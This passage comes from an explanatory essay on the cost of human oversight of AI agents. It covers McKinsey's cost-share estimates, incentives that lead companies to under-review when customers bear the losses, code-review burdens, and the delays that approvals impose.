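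Human oversight can be the largest expense in running an AI agent. For an agent that handles customer service in a bank, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs and the model's computing charges at 20 to 25%. At those shares, halving the oversight would save 35 to 37.5% of the variable costs, compared with 10 to 12.5% from halving the price of the model. McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting agents, gives no sample or method, so the figures are best read as one firm's estimate for one kind of agent.

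Oversight can make up a large share of the cost without being wasteful. In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening a bank account, the total cost falls from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30, although two to four teams of people still provide oversight. McKinsey expects risk and subject experts to review 10 to 20% of the agents' runs for such onboarding. A bank could keep reviews on this scale and still save about 80%. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person, and simplifying the remaining reviews. This would reduce c without necessarily reducing d, whereas telling the same reviewers to work faster would probably reduce both.

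### Who gains from speed and who bears the harm

The cost rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the business that decides how much to review may count only its own. Suppose that in the example week, customers bear $18,000 of each $20,000 loss and the company bears $2,000. Quick reviews of all 1,000 actions then cost the company $750 but prevent only $544 of its own losses, so it drops them. This saves the company $206 a week and leaves its customers with $4,896 more in losses.

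Careful reviews of the 20 riskiest actions would still save the company money, preventing $2,800 of its own losses for $300. But if the company bore only 1% of the harm, it would have no financial reason to review even those actions. Making companies pay for the damage their agents cause brings the losses they consider closer to the total harm. This works less well where money can't repair the harm, as when an agent publishes a patient's medical history, or where the victim never learns which company was responsible.

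Gains and burdens can also fall on different people within a company. At the company He and colleagues studied, management measured merged pull requests, so a developer who opened more of them helped to meet the target, while a colleague had twice as many to read. This measure counted the extra output but did not show that reviews had become less thorough. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside output targets, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

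People outside the company can also benefit from speed. If an agent prepares a refund in a minute but approval takes three days, the customer waits three days for the money. This delay belongs in the formula as part of the cost of review, but a company that ignores harm to its customers may ignore their waiting too. The company should pay a £30 refund at once because it can correct a mistake later, while the patient would presumably rather wait three days than have the agent send their medical history to the wrong address.
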